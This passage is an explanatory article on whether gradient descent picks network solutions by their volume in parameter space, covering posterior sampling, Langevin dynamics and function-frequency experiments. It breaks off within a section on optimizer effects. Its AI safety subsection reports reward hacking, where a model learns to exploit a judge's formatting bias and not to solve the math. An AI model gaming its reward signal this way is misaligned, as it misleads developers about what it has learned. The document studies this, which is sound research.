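# Does gradient descent pick neural network solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space?

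## What it means for training to choose solutions by volume

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. For most large networks, a great many settings of the weights match the examples equally well but can behave very differently on new inputs. Machine learning researchers have long asked why training so often finds settings that behave well on new inputs. According to the volume hypothesis, these settings fill far more of the space of possible weights than the ones that behave badly, and training mostly finds them because of their larger volume.

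### Training, and why its success is puzzling

A network's parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so a network with a million weights has a million-dimensional parameter space. Each point in the space is one complete setting of the weights. The training loss at a point measures how badly a network with those weights does on the training examples. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, a standard loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the correct labels.

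Training begins with random initialization, which draws each weight from a distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short step in that direction. It repeats this with new batches until the loss is low.

Generalization means doing well on inputs outside the training set. A neural network can generalize well even when it is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than training examples, although classical statistics suggests it should memorize its examples and fail on new ones. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network and a linear model of similar size, both overparameterized, on 50,000 small photographs. Both models classified every training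 image correctly, but on new images the network scored 92% and the linear model 49%.

Bad settings do exist for neural networks too. Huang and colleagues produced some on purpose, by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a further set of images. On photographs of house numbers, the resulting network got 100% of the training images right and 28.2% of the test images. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 97.1%. (Large language models are in many cases not overparameterized, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out, so the puzzle does not transfer to them unchanged.)

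The common explanation for why trained networks generalize is that gradient-based optimizers have an implicit bias toward solutions that do. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the extensive research on this bias. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes the volume hypothesis as an alternative, in which the architecture is mostly responsible for generalization and the optimizer only has to find a low loss.

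### From weights to functions

A neural network can compute the same function with different settings of its weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting to the function the network computes with it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) bases its other definitions on this map.

The prior *P*(*f*) is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution compute the function *f*. This is the function's prior volume. The likelihood *P*(*S*|*f*) is the probability of the training data *S* if *f* were the true rule. Mingard and colleagues use an all-or-nothing likelihood, equal to 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

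$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here *P*(*S*) is the total prior volume of all the functions that fit the training data. With an all-or-nothing likelihood, the posterior is the prior restricted to those functions and rescaled to sum to one. Given unlimited time, one could sample from it by Guess and Check, which draws random weights, discards them if they fail any training example, and stops at the first draw that passes. When the loss is graded instead, the posterior density at a point is proportional to its prior density times exp(−*L*), where *L* is the total training loss there.

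### A network with 27 settings

For example, a single unit might have two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if *w*1·*x*1 + *w*2·*x*2 + *b* > 0 and 0 otherwise. If the weights *w*1 and *w*2 and the bias *b* can each be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances, there are 27 possible settings, few enough to check by hand.

Twelve of the 27 settings compute "always 0". If *b* is −1, the sum gets above zero only when both weights and both inputs are 1, so eight of the nine settings with *b* = −1 never output 1. Four settings with *b* = 0 also never output 1. Another four settings compute "always 1", and the remaining 11 each compute a different function. The grid therefore covers 13 of the 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, and the other three have no volume on it.

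Suppose we now add the training examples (0,0)→0 and (1,0)→0. At (0,0) the sum is *b*, so the first example removes the nine settings with *b* = 1. The second removes the three with *b* = 0 and *w*1 = 1. Fifteen settings remain, and they compute four functions that differ only on inputs outside the training data.

| Function | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Settings | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
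| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 80% |
| *x*1 AND *x*2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Copy *x*2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% |
| *x*2 AND NOT *x*1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.7% |

Random sampling picks "always 0" 80% of the time. A rule that gave each of the four fitting functions an equal chance would pick it 25% of the time. The difference comes from the parameter-function map rather than the data, since all four functions fit the data perfectly.

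Part of the imbalance comes from the grid, where a sum of exactly zero counts as 0. In a comment on the blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, drocta calculated the volumes for the same unit with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a cube, and found that "always 1" takes 13/48 of the volume, OR 2/48 and AND 1/48. Flipping every sign shows that "always 0" also takes 13/48. After the same two examples, "always 0" has 13/18 of the remaining volume, or about 72%, so most of the effect persists with continuous weights.

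Whether the 80% is desirable depends on the true rule. If that rule is "copy *x*2", the function with by far the most volume is wrong on both unseen inputs. Choosing solutions by volume helps generalization only if high-volume functions resemble the rules behind real data.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers use "volume hypothesis" for claims that differ a good deal, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

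The sampling claim is that training draws from the Bayesian posterior. In the toy example, SGD run from many random starts would end at "always 0" four times in five. If this is true of real networks, the prior and the loss determine the probability of every outcome, and the choice of optimizer makes no difference. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this the strong volume hypothesis and think it is probably false for real networks. SGD is designed to find a single low-loss point, whereas stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method that adds noise, is designed to sample the posterior (*MCMC*, 2025). Mingard and colleagues test a weaker claim by comparing how often SGD reaches a given *function* with that function's posterior probability. The two could agree even if SGD favored some of the function's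 weight settings over others.

The basin claim is that the probability of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's prior volume, whatever training does inside it. How much this claims depends on the definition of "basin". A solution's catchment is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. Every run starts from a random draw, so the chance of reaching a solution is, almost by definition, the prior volume of its catchment. If "basin" means catchment, the claim is therefore close to a truism. It has more content under a narrower definition, such as the one Huang and colleagues use, where a basin is the set of points near a solution where the loss stays below 0.1. The claim is then that larger low-loss regions have correspondingly larger catchments. If so, a researcher could measure the region around a trained network and infer how likely training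 was to arrive there.

The sampling claim implies a version of the basin claim. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives the probability that a posterior sampler lands in a given minimum, which is proportional to the posterior mass of the basin around it. For basins that fit the data equally well, this probability is proportional to prior volume. The basin claim does not imply the sampling claim, because training could choose basins in proportion to their volume and still concentrate in one part of each.

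The majority claim is that weights that generalize well fill most of the region that fits the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) adopts this definition and distinguishes it from definitions based on basins. The claim does not depend on how the network is trained, and if it is true, Guess and Check would generalize too. It also does not require any single basin to be large. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) observes that many small basins with similar test performance can together have more volume than a big one. Pakman and colleagues object that whether a setting of the weights generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the network. They therefore regard volume as a consequence of something more basic, the tendency of architectures to give simple functions more volume.

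The majority claim can hold while the sampling claim fails. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a form of the majority claim that involves no optimizer, so their result doesn't show which solutions SGD finds. They draw a large network's weights uniformly from all those that fit the data, and assume that a much smaller network could reproduce the true rule. The large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, because much of its spare capacity can vary without changing the output. With enough data, these copies take up far more volume than the fits that generalize badly. The error then shrinks at a rate that depends on the sizes of both networks, but not on the large network's full capacity.

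Suppose 99% of the fitting region generalizes well. An optimizer will still nearly always find a good network if it departs from the posterior in ways unrelated to generalization, such as by stopping close to its starting point, but not if it systematically favors the other 1%. In the toy example, a search that tries the 27 settings in a fixed order, beginning with *w*1 = 0, *w*2 = 1, *b* = 0, stops immediately at "copy *x*2", no matter how many settings compute "always 0". A perfect posterior sampler can also generalize badly. If "copy *x*2" is the true function, the sampler finds it only one time in fifteen.

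So the full volume hypothesis, that volume is the main reason training generalizes, needs the majority claim plus some link between training and volume. Scherlis and Belrose write that link as an identity. For two low-loss regions *A* and *B*, such as one that generalizes and one that does not,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{training ends in }A)}{P(\text{training ends in }B)}=\log\frac{\text{prior volume of }A}{\text{prior volume of }B}+\log\frac{\text{mean density in }A}{\text{mean density in }B}$$

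The density term measures how much more or less often training ends in a region than expected from its prior volume alone. Under the sampling claim, this term is zero whenever the losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a weaker hypothesis, that the volume term only has to be larger than the density term at the end of training. This condition is enough to make volume the main cause, and SGD can satisfy it without being a Bayesian sampler.

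### Why volumes appear as logarithms

Volume in many dimensions is extremely sensitive to width. Fan and colleagues note that a minimum twice as flat as another along every one of *N* parameters (flat meaning that the loss rises slowly as the weights move) has 2^*N* times the volume. Even a region just 1% wider than another in each of a million directions has about 10^4321 times its volume.

The raw numbers are therefore useless for most purposes, so researchers take logarithms. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random initialization has a one in 10^(360 million) chance of producing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. In natural-log units, or nats, that is about 830 million. The 12-to-1 advantage of "always 0" over each of its rivals is about 2.5 nats.

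Logarithms also put volume and fit on one scale. Posterior mass is volume multiplied by exp(−*L*), where *L* is the total loss, so reducing the loss by *k* nats increases posterior mass as much as multiplying the volume by e^*k*.

If training chooses solutions by volume, its chance of reaching a region depends on how large that region is compared with the others that fit the data about as well. We can't conclude much from a small volume alone, since training reached the Pythia network even though its region is small.

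### Why it matters for AI safety

An exploit-like solution is a behavior that scores well by using a flaw in the training signal, without doing what the designers intended. Reward hacking in language models is a familiar example. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that gives a high score to a wrong answer to a math problem because of its formatting. A second model trained on that judge's scores can learn the formatting instead of the mathematics.

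If training chooses solutions in proportion to their volume, and exploit-like solutions have tiny volume compared with the intended ones, training will seldom find the exploit-like solutions as long as both kinds score the same. Developers would then have some protection they did not have to build, even against flaws nobody has noticed.

The advantage of a larger volume depends heavily on the condition that solutions score equally. Suppose the designers of the toy unit want "always 0", and somebody mislabels a third training example as (1,1)→1. All twelve "always 0" settings now fail, so their twelvefold advantage in volume no longer matters. Only AND and "copy *x*2" survive, with one setting each. The mislabeled example eliminates "always 0" completely because the likelihood is all-or-nothing. With a graded loss, the flawed signal would have to outweigh the difference in volume. Exploits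 attract attention because they often score *better* than honest work, so a small volume protects against them only until the better score makes up for it.

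## Theory of stochastic gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Most theoretical work on whether SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior compares it with Langevin dynamics, a procedure much like gradient descent that provably does so, given enough time. The comparison is mostly evidence against the claim that SGD does the same, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a basin's volume determines how likely training is to end up in it.

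### Langevin dynamics

Let *L*(*w*) be the total training loss at weights *w*, and ∇*L* its gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Each step of Langevin dynamics moves the weights against the gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-h\,\nabla L(w_t)+\sqrt{2hT}\;\xi_t$$

Here *h* is the step size and *ξ* is a fresh set of standard Gaussian random numbers, one for each weight. The temperature *T* sets the strength of the noise.

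To see where this leads, imagine a huge number of copies of the network taking these steps independently, with density *p*(*w*) in parameter space. The gradient term carries copies toward lower loss, which gives a flow of −*p*∇*L*. The noise spreads copies from crowded places to empty ones, which gives a flow of −*T*∇*p*. The two flows cancel everywhere if *T*∇*p* = −*p*∇*L*, and the density with that property is

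$$p(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/T}$$

Once the copies have this density, it stays the same as they move, so it is the stationary density. At *T* = 1 and with a uniform prior, it is exactly the posterior. A Gaussian prior only requires an extra term in *L*, called weight decay, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that, for a two-layer network, Langevin training at temperature *T* samples the posterior for data with noise of variance *T*/2 and a prior whose variance is *T* divided by the strength of the weight decay.

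The temperature also changes how large a difference in volume a lower loss can offset. In the posterior, a loss advantage of *k* nats offsets a deficit of *k* nats in log volume, but at temperature *T* it offsets *k*/*T* nats. At *T* = 0.1, a region with a loss one nat lower is as probable as a region 22,000 times larger.

These results hold only when the steps are small. For a one-dimensional loss *aw*²/2, the exact stationary variance is *T*/*a*, but steps of size *h* increase it to *T*/(*a*(1 − *ha*/2)). With *a* = 4, *T* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, the variance is 0.31 instead of 0.25.

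Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics replaces the full gradient with the gradient on a random batch. The error this introduces in each step shrinks in proportion to the step size *h*, while the added noise shrinks only as the square root of *h*. With small enough steps, the added noise dominates and the samples still approximately follow the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that smaller steps make the sampler explore more slowly, and that the samples spread too widely if the step size stays fixed.

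Even with perfect steps, the sampler needs some time, called the mixing time, before its distribution barely depends on where it started. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum is typically exponential in the height of the barrier around it. Because the loss is summed over the training examples, barriers can be very high. A barrier of only 0.01 nats per example becomes 500 nats on 50,000 examples, and e^500 is about 10^217. Scherlis and Belrose therefore accept that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples the posterior of a deep network in principle, but only with unrealistically long mixing times. SGD has the same problem, and others that Langevin dynamics doesn't have.

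### The temperature of SGD

SGD adds no noise on purpose. Its noise comes from the choice of batches, since the gradient on a few examples differs from the gradient on all of them. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le treat this difference as Gaussian and match its variance to that of a Langevin-like equation. The strength of the noise then depends on a single number, the noise scale:

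$$g=\varepsilon\left(\frac{n}{B}-1\right)\approx\frac{\varepsilon n}{B}$$

where *ε* is the learning rate (the step size for the average loss), *n* the number of training examples and *B* the batch size. Doubling the learning rate has about the same effect on *g* as halving the batch. If the batch noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, SGD would be Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to *g*.

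Smith and Le also estimate how much a posterior sampler would prefer one minimum to another. Near a minimum with loss *L*0 (including weight decay), the log of the posterior mass is approximately

$$-L_0-\frac12\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}$$

up to a constant that all minima share. The *λ*i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and give the curvature along each of its main directions. The plain *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. If two minima have equal loss but one is four times as curved in 100 directions, the sharper one has about 69 nats less mass.

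If noise drives SGD toward broad minima and the gradient drives it toward deep ones, some intermediate amount of noise should work best. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. These results support the idea that the noise scale is what matters for test accuracy, but they don't show that SGD's stationary density is the posterior. Smith and Le knew that batch noise is uneven, and relied on earlier experiments showing that it still steered SGD away from sharp minima.

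*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that Fioresi and colleagues later defined a separate temperature for each layer and found in measurements that it did not simply follow *ε*/*B*.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, inferred the temperature of SGD from measurements instead of assuming a formula. They trained small image networks at many fixed learning rates and recorded the average loss *U* and the entropy *S*, a measure of how widely the weights vary. A Langevin sampler at temperature *T* minimizes *U* − *TS*, so they estimated *T* as the ratio of a small change in *U* to the matching change in *S*. For a network too small to memorize its training images, the temperature was positive and rose smoothly with the learning rate. The temperature of a larger network that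 could fit every image behaved similarly at moderate learning rates but fell toward zero at low ones.

A network with zero loss on every example has zero gradient on every batch, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving. The entropy estimates are rough (each uses 1,000 successive positions from one run), but this argument doesn't depend on them. It matters for the volume hypothesis, which is mainly about networks that can fit all their training data. At low learning rates such a network settles at one point instead of sampling, so whatever makes it favor large regions has to act earlier in training.

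### Inside a single minimum

Mandt and colleagues give the most exact account of what SGD samples while noise remains. They assume that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

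$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{B}\,C$$

where *A* is the Hessian of the average loss and *C* is the covariance of the gradient noise from single examples.

The equation is simplest when curvature and noise have the same main directions. Along a direction with curvature *a* and noise variance *c*, the weights have variance *εc*/(2*Ba*), while the posterior has variance 1/(*na*). The two are equal if *ε* = 2*B*/(*nc*). A single learning rate can satisfy this in every direction only if *c* is the same in all of them. When it is not, Mandt and colleagues show that the closest match comes from using the average of *c* in this formula. They also show that rescaling each update with the inverse of the noise covariance can produce exact posterior samples.

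Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice the noise is stronger in steeper directions. If *c* is proportional to *a*, the curvature cancels out of the first formula and the weights spread equally in all directions. For example, if one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, the posterior is ten times as wide along the second, but SGD's distribution is equally wide along both.

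Mandt and colleagues tested their prediction on linear and logistic regression, and the observed covariances closely matched it. They were tuning SGD to make it an efficient sampler, so the match does not imply that ordinary training samples the posterior. The match also doesn't help predict which minimum SGD will reach.

### Uneven noise and the wrong potential

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, drop the assumption of a quadratic loss. They assume that SGD has a unique stationary density and write it as exp(−Φ/*T*), with *T* = *ε*/(2*B*). The stationary density of Langevin dynamics has the same form, with the loss in place of Φ. They prove that Φ is the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every point. Otherwise, two regions with the same volume and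 the same loss can have different values of Φ, and SGD visits the region with the lower Φ more often.

The noise they measured was far from isotropic. On three small image classifiers, the rank of the noise covariance was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so batch noise pushes the weights in only a small fraction of the available directions. This violates an assumption that Mandt and colleagues needed, that there is noise in every direction. They suggested adding a little artificial noise where it was missing.

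Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating. In Langevin dynamics, the probability flows due to the gradient and the noise cancel at every point, but a density can also stay constant while probability moves in closed loops. Chaudhari and Soatto constructed a two-dimensional example in which a strong circulating force makes SGD converge to loops around a saddle point, although the force leaves the stationary density unchanged. They also trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights moved slowly and periodically and stayed correlated over long gaps, which random jitter around a minimum would not produce.

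The proof about loops also assumes that the circulating part of the motion has no net flow into or out of any region. Chaudhari and Soatto concede that people train deep networks for only a few passes, so a real run may stop long before any stationary density applies. This weakens their account of what SGD samples, but it doesn't support the sampling claim, which also depends on the stationary density.

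### The choice between basins

Even without noise, the posterior can fail to describe the distribution of weights inside a basin. In an appendix, Scherlis and Belrose consider weights that start from a standard Gaussian and follow the gradient continuously downhill on a quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature *a*, the distance to the minimum shrinks as e^(−*at*), so the distribution contracts exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones. The table gives the standard deviation of the weights along directions with curvatures of 4 and 1.

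| | Steep direction | Flat direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time 1 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 20 |
| Time 2 | 0.00034 | 0.14 | 403 |
| Posterior | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.6 |

The ratio keeps growing, while the posterior's ratio stays at 1.6. Adding isotropic noise would restore a density determined by the loss, as in Langevin dynamics, but noise that is stronger in steep directions would not.

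Scherlis and Belrose respond by restricting the claim to which basin a run ends in. They use "basin" to mean all the points from which gradient descent leads to a given low-loss region. Contraction within a basin can make the probability density there very uneven, but it moves no probability across the basin's edge, so it cannot change how often noiseless runs end in that basin.

This version is easily reconciled with the counterexample, but it implies little about the size of the low-loss region itself. Suppose two catchments have equal prior volume, but the low-loss region in one is twice as wide in each of 100 directions. A posterior sampler would end up in the wider region about 10^30 times as often as in the narrower one, while noiseless gradient descent would end up in each half the time. For training to favor large low-loss regions, either those regions must also have large catchments,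 or batch noise must move the weights out of the narrow ones before they settle.

An identity splits the odds of two outcomes into a volume term and a density term. Before the first step, the weights follow the initialization distribution exactly, so the density term is zero. It grows during training, and the theory so far doesn't bound how large it gets.

In one special case, gradient descent without noise produces exact posterior samples, with all the randomness coming from initialization. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) considers infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. At initialization, these networks compute random functions with a Gaussian distribution, described completely by a kernel that gives the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs. If gradient descent changes only the last layer, the trained network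 is an exact sample from the posterior over functions.

If gradient descent changes all the layers, as it normally does, the result is no longer a posterior sample. The neural tangent kernel then determines how a correction at one input affects the output at another, and it does not match the kernel of the prior. Bobby He and colleagues recover a posterior by adding a fixed random function to each network before training, but its prior differs from the one that the initialization defines. So even the weaker claim about functions is not exactly true in this limit. Mingard and colleagues have measured how close it comes to being true in finite networks.

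### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

Another weakness of the quadratic models is that the minima of neural networks are not really bowls. Many directions have no curvature, and the low-loss region can have a complicated shape. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material such as soil, with the low-loss weights as the pores. In open space, a randomly moving particle moves about √*t* from its start in time *t*. Obstacles and dead ends slow it down, and the weights of networks late in training also drift more slowly than √*t*.

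The model has two main quantities. The local learning coefficient *λ* describes how much low-loss volume there is near a point, and the spectral dimension *d* describes how quickly SGD spreads through that volume. Together they give an effective diffusion rate

$$D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d}$$

where *ξ* is the distance over which the model averages out fine detail. In a region where *D* is roughly constant, and with the learning-rate factor set to 1, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−*L*/(*nD*)). This is a tempered posterior, one with a temperature other than 1, and the temperature here is *nD*. It varies from region to region with *λ* and *d*. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a correction for accessibility: SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some areas because it can't reasonably reach others.

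The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a local learning coefficient that is constant nearby, and a stationary state that exists at least approximately. In the abstract of their ICLR paper, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit the result to "vanilla SGD" and to a local stationary state "if it exists". The theory does not fully cover Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that such optimizers partly undo the volume advantage of simple functions.

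The most doubtful assumption is that a single number can describe the noise in all directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that a small learning rate and large batches shrink the whole noise matrix until it is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. But scaling down a matrix doesn't change the ratios between its eigenvalues. The noise becomes weaker but no more even across directions, so Chaudhari and Soatto's objection still stands.

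Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on small language models and image classifiers, where a power law accounted for at least 98% of the variation in how far the weights had moved. This supports slow diffusion, but a network could diffuse slowly without sampling anything like the posterior. They tested the posterior itself on a much smaller scale, training 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points in two interlocking crescents, then grouping the solutions into clusters. One cluster had a larger share under SGD than under the approximate posterior. After the correction for temperature, the two distributions over clusters nearly coincided, with a divergence of 0.009.

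The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose *ξ* by comparing how well different values fit the observed SGD distribution. They also approximated the posterior by running stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest learning coefficient. Samplers that start there can sample the posterior near those solutions, but they would probably miss any large region of good fits that SGD never reached.

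## Experiments comparing how often training and random sampling reach the same function

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without knowing how SGD moves through parameter space. They train the same network many times from different random starts, record which function each run learns, and compare how often each function appears with its posterior probability. If the two agree, SGD behaves as if it samples functions from the posterior, even if it doesn't sample weights that way.

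### Random weights mostly compute simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network can compute almost all of them. They estimated the network's prior over these functions by sampling up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counting how often each function appeared.

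Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The *r*-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89*r*), so the most common one made up about 1% of all draws. If this pattern holds for all functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though only the largest can be checked with this sample. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the result.

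The common functions were also simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each input. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they estimated it with a method from file compression, Lempel-Ziv complexity. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. The estimate is

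$$K(f)=\log_2 n\cdot\frac{N(x)+N(x_{\text{reversed}})}{2}$$

where *x* is the string, *n* its length and *N* the number of words. For 128 bits, log2 *n* is 7. The alternating string 0101… has three words and a complexity of 21, while "always 0" gets 7 by definition.

A theorem from algorithmic information theory leads one to expect a relation between complexity and volume:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

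*P*(*f*) is the prior volume of the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is its estimated complexity. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on *f*. If *a* = 1, the upper limit on *P*(*f*) is about 10^21 times lower for a function that is 70 units more complex than another.

If a network's architecture is easy to describe, a function with a large volume must be simple. One can describe the function by describing the architecture and then giving a codeword for the function. An efficient code gives functions with large volumes short codewords, of about log2(1/*P*(*f*)) bits, and the function's complexity can't be much more than the length of the whole description.

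The bound allows a simple function to have a tiny volume, and some do. For example, a very short program can copy a long string of bits, but a fully connected network has no compact way to do this. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, the writer of the blog post under discussion agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure for neural networks.

The bound also holds if every function has the same volume, so it isn't evidence that a network favors simple functions. The evidence for that comes mainly from sampling and from proofs about special cases. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a single unit with random weights and no bias term is equally likely to produce every possible number of 1s in its output. With seven inputs there are 128 possible numbers, and only the function that always outputs 0 has no 1s, so that function alone has 1/128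 of the volume. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, derives an exponential bias toward simple functions from the repeated application of logical rules in a fully connected architecture.

Volume also limits how badly a posterior sampler can generalize. Let *P*(*S*) be the total prior volume of the functions that fit *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of examples, the sampler's expected error *ε* on new inputs satisfies

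$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

The larger the volume of parameters that fit the data, the lower the error limit the theorem guarantees. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated this limit for networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, had an error of 2.3% on handwritten digits, against a limit of 13.4%. On small color photographs, the error was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%. The theorem is about posterior samplers, but these networks were trained with SGD. Their staying under the limits is only weak evidence that SGD behaves like a posterior sampler, because any optimizer that generalizes well enough would do the same.

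They then compared training with the posterior on the seven-input network. Training on 118 of the 128 inputs leaves ten outputs free, so 1,024 functions fit the data. Plain SGD did not fit the data, so they used Adam and a version of SGD that concentrates on the examples it gets wrong. With a prior that allowed large weights, the frequency with which training found each function agreed closely with the function's posterior probability, apart from some scatter. The agreement was much worse with a narrower prior.

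This dependence is a problem because the prior is supposed to come from the initialization, not from whatever fits best. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the weights of networks trained on images varied much less than their prior assumed. When they used the measured variance instead, their limits on the error rose above 50%, which made the limits useless for a task with two classes. They suggested that SGD might be biased toward good solutions more strongly than volume alone predicts, perhaps because it tends to end up in flat regions.

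### Counting where training ends

Mingard and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a small set of test inputs, usually 100. They didn't need to compare labels on the training inputs because they only counted networks that got all of those right. Every task had two classes, so 100 test inputs allow 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30.

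Researchers estimate *P*SGD, the probability that training ends at a given function, by training a network many times from random initial weights. They stop each run when the network first classifies every training example correctly, then record its labels on the test inputs. They discard runs that never fit the training data. After between 10,000 and a million runs, the share of runs that ended at a function is the estimate of its *P*SGD.

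The posterior probability *P*B is harder to estimate. Guess and Check is impractical because random weights almost never fit 10,000 examples. Mingard and colleagues instead approximate the network by its infinitely wide limit, a Gaussian process, which is a random function with Gaussian outputs. For squared error, an exact formula gives the distribution of the test outputs given the training labels. They sample from that distribution, convert positive outputs to one label and all others to the other, and count the results as before.

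Cross-entropy, the standard −log *p* loss for classification, has no such formula, so they divide an estimate of the function's prior volume by an estimate of *P*(*S*). Both estimates come from expectation propagation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian one.

The tasks were telling even digits from odd ones, separating two groups of clothing items, judging whether film reviews were positive, and classifying radar readings of the upper atmosphere. The networks included fully connected and convolutional networks and, for the reviews, a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence. The training sets had 10,000 images, 45,000 reviews or 301 radar readings.

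In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used squared error to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on the digits. They trained it a million times and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

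A factor of ten, which would be a poor match in most experiments, is small here because the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. SGD and the posterior favor the same tiny fraction of functions. Only 166,751 functions, about one in 10^25, make three or fewer errors on the 100 test images, and both methods nearly always produce one of them. The experiment rules out the idea that the prior is neutral and only SGD favors functions that generalize.

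However, the 913 functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. The agreement therefore mostly depends on at most 100 error rates, one for each image, many of them close to zero. SGD and a Gaussian process could agree on these rates simply because both often misclassify the same few badly written digits.

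One comparison is evidence against that explanation. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, also produced a low error, 1.69%, but the functions it found in ten million samples covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. So the posterior matched SGD better than a theory of gradient descent did. Mingard and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that it happened because the theory assumes an infinitely small learning rate.

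The other tasks gave correlations reported as ranging from "reasonable" to strong. For the digits, agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

### Optimizer, batch size and learning rate

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer, so if two training methods reach functions at different rates, at least one of them departs from it. Mingard and colleagues measured such differences and call them second-order effects. With Adam and cross-entropy, the average error on the digits changed as follows.

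| Batch size | Learning rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
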